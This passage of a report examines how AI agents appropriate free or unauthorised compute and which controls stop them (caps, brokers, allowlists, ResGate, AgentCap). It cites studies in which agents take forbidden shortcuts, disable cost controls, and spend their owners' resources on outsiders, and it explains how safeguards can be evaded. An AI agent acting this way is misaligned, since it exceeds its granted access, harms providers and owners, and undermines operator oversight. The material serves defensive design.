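If the base distribution instead resembled those agents' behaviour when the official route was blocked (17.6% shortcuts), plans that use the server could fill the entire cheapest tenth, and the quantilizer would offer no protection. The quantilizer would never use the server if the base distribution contained only permitted plans, but someone would first have to decide which plans are permitted.

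### Whether strict rules make agents stop too often

An agent that keeps to approved sources will sometimes have to stop and wait. If it runs out of money at 2 a.m. and the project manager arrives at 9, it loses seven hours. Answering the agent's questions also takes people's time. If each question takes a $60-an-hour employee ten minutes, five of them cost $50, as much as the group's spending limit.

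Frequent questions can also weaken the safeguard. OpenAI warned in the 2025 Spec that users who must confirm trivial actions may start approving everything by habit. This is a good reason to settle which sources are approved before the job starts, much as Condor's researchers did with workstation owners.

The best available evidence suggests that a clear prohibition does little to reduce task completion when a legitimate route exists. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents finished nearly every task when the official route was open, even though most of those task versions forbade the shortcut. Few finished when the official route was blocked, but those that stopped had followed the company's policy, so an operator who judged them by completion alone would count correct behaviour as failure.

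These experiments provide less evidence about unnecessary stops, because their designers knew which actions the rules allowed. Real permissions are often unclear, so unnecessary stops may be more common in practice. An operator can measure how often they happen by recording each request and its answer. If the project manager has approved the same university computing cluster nine times out of ten, and its administrators agree, the group should add the cluster to the list.

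For urgent jobs, the operator can approve a reserve in advance. At $2 per 1,000 pages, an extra $100 would let the agent process another 50,000 pages overnight through the paid service without waking anyone.

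## Checking permission when an agent acquires or uses a resource

A spending cap does almost nothing to prevent an agent from appropriating computing resources, because compute that costs the operator nothing doesn't count toward the cap. An operator who lets an agent spend $100 overnight will probably set a cap to limit the cost of mistakes, but preventing appropriation requires checking permission, either when the agent acquires a resource or each time it uses one.

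### What a spending cap counts

Many cloud budgets send alerts but don't stop spending. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes an alerts-only budget, which tracks costs and sends emails when they pass a threshold. A spend cap also pauses the service. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap covers one service in one project and doesn't affect other projects. Requests already in progress still finish, and the customer pays for anything used before the cap takes effect. At $125,000 an hour, the fastest rate in the reseller cases, a ten-minute delay would cost about $21,000.

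To act quickly, Google usually estimates spending from list prices and ignores credits. If the research group had $300 of trial credit and a $50 cap, Google would pause the service after about $50 worth of use, even though the group owed nothing. This could help an owner with donated credits, who wouldn't see misuse on the bill. The cap wouldn't stop the group's agent from claiming a second trial, because the new account would have its own projects and no cap. It also wouldn't cover the open server, which isn't in Google Cloud. If the agent used the other department's key, the charges would count towards any cap that department had set, and could lock its own staff out for the rest of the month.

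A cap also works only if the agent can't remove it. Anyone with the right billing permission can lift an enforced cap, which then won't trigger again that month unless someone raises the amount. In *Instrumental Choices*, Gemini 3.1 Pro disabled a simulated company's cost controls, so the operator should withhold that permission from the agent.

Services built for agents have similar limits. Cloudflare (2026), which runs websites and applications for its customers, describes a system it designed with Stripe that lets agents open accounts and buy services. By default, an agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider. An agent using ten providers could therefore spend $1,000 a month, and free accounts would not count toward the limit at all.

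Zhu and Wang prove that for any cap above zero, however low, there is a set of rules that an agent can break using only free acquisitions. The four aliases that each enrolled a free worker broke a one-worker rule this way.

An operator can limit quantities other than money. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes budgets for tokens, calls and time. A limit on workers would catch the four aliases if the program counting them had a record that they all belonged to one task. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) applies this idea to tokens. Each step of a task gets its ordinary allowance once, and the agent can't renew it by retrying, restarting or changing its identity.

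Some rules can't be written as separate limits. For example, an operator might let a helper agent read private files or publish to the internet, but not both. Refunds cause a different problem, because a refund restores the agent's budget but the account it bought may still work. The agent could then buy a second account with the same money and have two.

### Six stages for one free account

Zhu and Wang propose a broker, a program that acquires resources on the agent's behalf and decides when the agent may use them. Suppose the research group lets its agent open one free cloud account, only for processing the scanned pages. The acquisition would go through six stages:

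1. Propose. The agent asks the broker for a free account with a particular provider. The broker checks that the group's authorization is still valid and covers that provider and purpose.
2. Reserve. The broker sets aside whatever the acquisition will use up, such as money for a paid machine. A free account may need nothing set aside, so a check that ended here would let it through.
3. Dispatch. The broker sends the request with a reference that stays the same on every retry. If the provider's reply gets lost, trying again can't give the agent a second usable account.
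4. Quarantine. The provider opens the account and returns a password or key, which the broker stores where the agent can't read it.
5. Resolve. The broker finds out from the provider what the account can do and who controls it. The agent may have asked for a basic account and received one with administrator rights. If the broker can't establish a relevant fact, it either assumes the worst case or leaves the account in quarantine.
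6. Activate. The broker considers the account together with everything the group's agents already hold. If the combination is within the rules, the agent receives a reference that lets it send work through the broker without learning the password.

The broker checks again before each use. If the agent had four helpers that each requested an account under a different name, the broker would trace all four requests to the research group, activate one account and leave the other three in quarantine. If the active account were cancelled, the broker could activate another only once it had reliable evidence that nobody could still use the cancelled one.

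But by then the provider has opened four accounts. If its terms allow one per customer, the group has broken them, even if it never uses the other three. The provider loses little if nobody spends the credit, but it would be better to count accounts both before sending the request and at activation.

The broker also enforces the operator's rules, which may differ from the provider's. If the group had allowed its agent four free accounts, the broker would activate all four. It would apply a provider's limit of one only if someone had added that limit to the rules.

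### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang tested the design on five kinds of resource: paid services, quotas, compute, credentials and helper agents. For each kind they wrote four harmless sequences of events and eight unsafe ones, such as splitting an acquisition among aliases or using a resource before the checks had finished. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. It rejected 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource, so checking at only one of these points would have missed some of them.

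The resources were simulated, and no AI model chose any of the actions. The researchers wrote both the rules and the attempts to break them. The perfect score therefore shows that the program follows its rules in these cases, but not how it would handle an agent that tried something the researchers hadn't thought of.

A more realistic test connected parts of OpenAI's and Google's coding agents to software that starts containers, which are isolated environments for running programs. Both legitimate attempts succeeded, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized start request. In the simulated tests, the checks for a whole sequence took a median of about two milliseconds, excluding network and storage delays. Speed is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Describing each provider's accounts in enough detail for the broker to interpret them would take much longer.

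The safety proofs depend on 11 assumptions. The most important is that every acquisition and every protected use goes through the broker. The tested version excludes general use of the command line and direct network connections, but many agents need both to do their work. An agent with direct network access could send the scanned pages straight to the open server. It wouldn't have to sign up, so there would be no password for the broker to hold. The agent could also read the key in the shared folder without asking anyone. The broker is therefore better suited to stopping a second trial than to stopping an agent from using an open server or a key it has found.

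The broker also needs providers to report reliably which accounts they create and who controls them. The system described by Cloudflare supplies some of this information. Stripe confirms the user's identity, and Cloudflare then connects the agent to the account under the user's email address, or creates one if none exists. A person has to accept the terms of service. Cloudflare therefore knows whom the agent represents, which an ordinary sign-up form might not reveal. But the agent can use the account's credentials as soon as it receives them, so the operator has no chance to inspect the account first.

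Some free compute requires no sign-up. *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, an announcement by Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque, describes how an agent can put a program online through a temporary account, which Cloudflare deletes after 60 minutes unless a person claims it. Cloudflare informs the agent of this option through its own software. Using the account as intended is grade-one access, so Cloudflare has no reason to object, but the agent's operator might. For example, a research group's agent could put some of the group's confidential pages on an outside service without leaving a bill or lasting account that would alert the group.

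### Agents that spend their owner's resources on outsiders

An agent with access to paid compute can also become a source of free compute for other people. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this resource hijacking in *Beyond Direct Access*. An outsider asks someone else's agent to do a job, and the agent does it with its owner's resources, so the outsider doesn't need the owner's password.

The researchers demonstrated this with two of their own agents. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, one agent used its paid model access to run an evaluation for an outsider. In a group on Lark, a workplace chat service, the other used its owner's graphics chips to train a model for an outsider.

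A larger test, ResourceHijackBench, has 300 scenarios with three prompts each. The scenarios cover computing hardware, credentials, quotas and budgets, private information, official identities and communication channels. Each of the 900 cases ran in a simulated environment that recorded what the agent did, so an attack didn't count as successful if the agent only claimed to have done the job. In a comparison, the attacker asked for the resource itself instead of asking the agent to use it.

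| Model | Attacker asks for the resource | Attacker asks the agent to use it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.6% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.6% | 70.0% |

The models nearly always did not reveal the key, but in most cases they then did the work anyway. For computing hardware alone, attackers succeeded in 55% to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

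Gemini's lower rate doesn't mean it was more careful. In 83.3% of its failed cases, it never used the resource. Only 4.8% involved a refusal or another response based on safety or permission, compared with about half for each of the other models.

The rates may also overstate how willing agents are to serve people they know to be outsiders. In the unprotected runs, the agent had no verified information about who sent the request, and agents normally assume that the person instructing them is entitled to do so. When an owner connects an agent to a public chat without giving it a way to tell colleagues from strangers, the agent is much like an open server.

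A cost-minimizing agent could get free computing from another agent without using a stolen key. If the research group's agent asked another department's assistant to summarize 10,000 pages, the assistant might do so at its own department's expense. Zeng and colleagues' results show that such a request might well succeed, but they tested requests written for attackers, which doesn't show that an agent told to save money would make one.

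### How ResGate checks a request

The ResGate defence examines a request before the agent starts work. A small language model identifies which kind of resource the request involves and what the requester wants to do with it. An ordinary program then looks up whether the requester is allowed to use the resource that way. It takes the requester's identity from the login system and ignores any claim of authority in the request.

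ResGate reduced the average success rate of attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 84.1% to 23.6%. The agent completed 89.3% of authorized tasks with ResGate and 90.4% without it. A written policy in the agent's instructions reduced the attack success rate only to 57.1%, and the agent completed just 64.6% of authorized tasks. An operator who relies on a written policy alone may block many authorized tasks and still leave the agent open to attack.

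The test was easy in one respect, because attackers had permission only to check a resource's status, and the authorized tasks all came from one user who was allowed to do everything. A real university also has people with partial permissions, such as a student who may use the graphics chips for one project but not another. ResGate's model includes the purpose of a request, but the program doesn't check it, so the student could use the chips for either project.

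Because the attackers had almost no permissions, the small model must have misclassified the requests that got through, either as involving no valuable resource or as status checks. These errors were most common for private information, where 58.7% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 12.7% for computing hardware.

ResGate checks only the opening request, which limits its usefulness against cost-minimizing agents. The research group's request is harmless and comes from an authorized user, so ResGate would approve it. If the agent found the open server four hours later and decided to use it, ResGate would have no new request to check.

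### Permission that changes during a job

A check when the agent acts can catch decisions it makes partway through a task, as well as changes in permission. For example, if a colleague lends the research group a server at noon but needs it back at 10 p.m., the check can catch an agent that starts its job at 11 p.m. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories for three agent products, all describing flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the user's approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed.

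Santos-Grueiro then told five models the authorization rule and changed permissions while they worked. Prompt notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorized actions by three of the models and some by the other two. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. The colleague therefore can't count on the agent to check again at 11. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out the action confirm at that moment that exactly that action is currently approved.

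An agent can also lose the user's limits during a long job, because many agents replace a conversation with a summary when it grows too long for the model. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) studies systems that infer an agent's permissions from the user's requests. After a conversation was summarized, such a system could permit an action it had refused before. If the summary left out "do not open new accounts", the system might allow the second trial. The operator should keep such limits in a separate file that the checking program reads and the agent can't change.

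*AgentCap* (2026) checks every tool call against a signed permission that names the agent, session, action and resource, and sets a budget and an expiry time. An agent can pass some of its permissions to a helper it starts, but the helper can never have more permissions than that agent. In two standard tests of whether planted text can misdirect an agent, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.4 with this protection. Those tests involve outsiders manipulating an agent, so they are only indirect evidence of whether the protection would stop an agent from using free compute it finds by itself.

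### Controls that operators already have

Most operators won't build a broker for a job that costs $50. They can get much of the protection from ordinary controls.

The most useful check for the research group is a list of approved services, enforced by the network. If the agent's machine can connect only to the hosted model and the group's own storage, the agent can't send pages to the open server, whatever it concludes about the price. The list has to cover connections inside the university as well as to the internet. But it doesn't restrict which account the agent uses at an approved service, so the agent can still use the other department's key if that key is for a cloud company on the list.

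The group could also have its agent choose services from a catalogue. Stripe's documentation describes how a coding agent can add services, including free plans, through a single set of commands that leaves a record. The agent then has an official way to get free compute, and the operator can see in one place what it has added. This is a safeguard only if the agent can't easily sign up for services elsewhere.

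Giving an agent its own identity helps prevent it from using stolen or borrowed keys. An agent working under a researcher's login can open every folder the researcher can, including the one with the key. If it has its own login with access only to the scanned pages, it never finds the key. Stripe similarly keeps separate credentials for testing and for the live product, and agents use the testing ones by default.

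Quotas can limit how many machines or accounts the agent holds, but only within systems the operator controls, and a new account elsewhere comes with a new quota. Alerts can help catch those accounts. The group could have sign-up confirmations sent to a shared mailbox, so that somebody would see a second trial the next morning and close it. The provider would have lost some credit by then, but probably much less than if the agent had kept using the account for a month.

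Large cloud companies also separate permission to start a machine from permission to give it a role, which determines what programs running on the machine may do. Without this separation, an agent allowed to start an ordinary machine could give it an administrator's role and then use it to do things the agent itself isn't allowed to do.

AWS's *Grant permissions to attach an IAM role to an instance* explains that a user needs a permission called PassRole to launch a machine with a role, so that only approved users can set up a service with a role that grants permissions. It recommends naming the roles a user may assign, because a wildcard would cover every role in the account. Google Cloud's *Roles for service account authentication* describes an equivalent requirement, but notes that some services used to let people attach identities without that permission. The research group could let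 its agent start machines and assign them just one role, which can only read the scanned pages.

### Which control catches which grade

The table compares these controls with the four grades of access. "Misses" means the control has no effect on an agent that goes ahead.

| Control | 1. Free offer, within its terms | 2. Free offer, beyond its terms | 3. Unguarded compute | 4. Someone else's credentials |
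|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the operator's spending | Allows | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Approved-service list, enforced by the network | Allows if listed | Stops, unless the service is listed | Stops, unless the machine is listed | Stops, unless the service is listed |
| Separate identity for the agent | Allows | Misses | Misses | Stops, if the agent can't read the key |
| Quota on machines and accounts | Allows up to the quota | Stops only within the operator's own systems | Misses | Misses |
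| Alert on new accounts | Reports | Reports afterwards | Misses | Misses |
| Separate permission to assign a role | Allows | Misses | Misses | Stops the agent from giving a machine a role it may not assign |
| Check of the opening request, as in ResGate | Allows | Misses a choice made midway | Misses a choice made midway | Misses a choice made midway |
| Broker for each acquisition | Allows | Stops, if the rules include the provider's limit | Misses, if the agent can connect directly | Misses, if the agent already has the key |

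The approved-service list blocks the open server, and the separate identity keeps the agent away from the key. A second trial at a listed service is harder to prevent, because the agent connects to an approved address and doesn't need anyone else's password. A broker could stop it, but a simpler solution could be to give the agent no way to sign up for anything, so that it has to ask a person.

No control in the table reliably stops an agent from using an approved service, through the group's own account, in a way that the service's terms forbid. For example, the group might add a free chat website to its approved list without noticing that its terms prohibit automated use. The controls also can't correct an outdated list. If a laboratory decides to stop sharing its server but tells nobody, the agent will keep using the server with the operator's approval.

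Operators also have little financial reason to enforce limits that protect somebody else. A group that wants a second trial can leave the provider's limit out of its rules, and none of the controls in the table would then stop it. Providers have sign-up checks for this reason, and other owners also need protection that doesn't depend on the operator. The other department could cancel the key in the shared folder, issue a new one that only its staff can read, and set a spending cap on its account. Charges made with the new key would appear on the department's bill, so the cap would limit its loss if someone else obtained the key.
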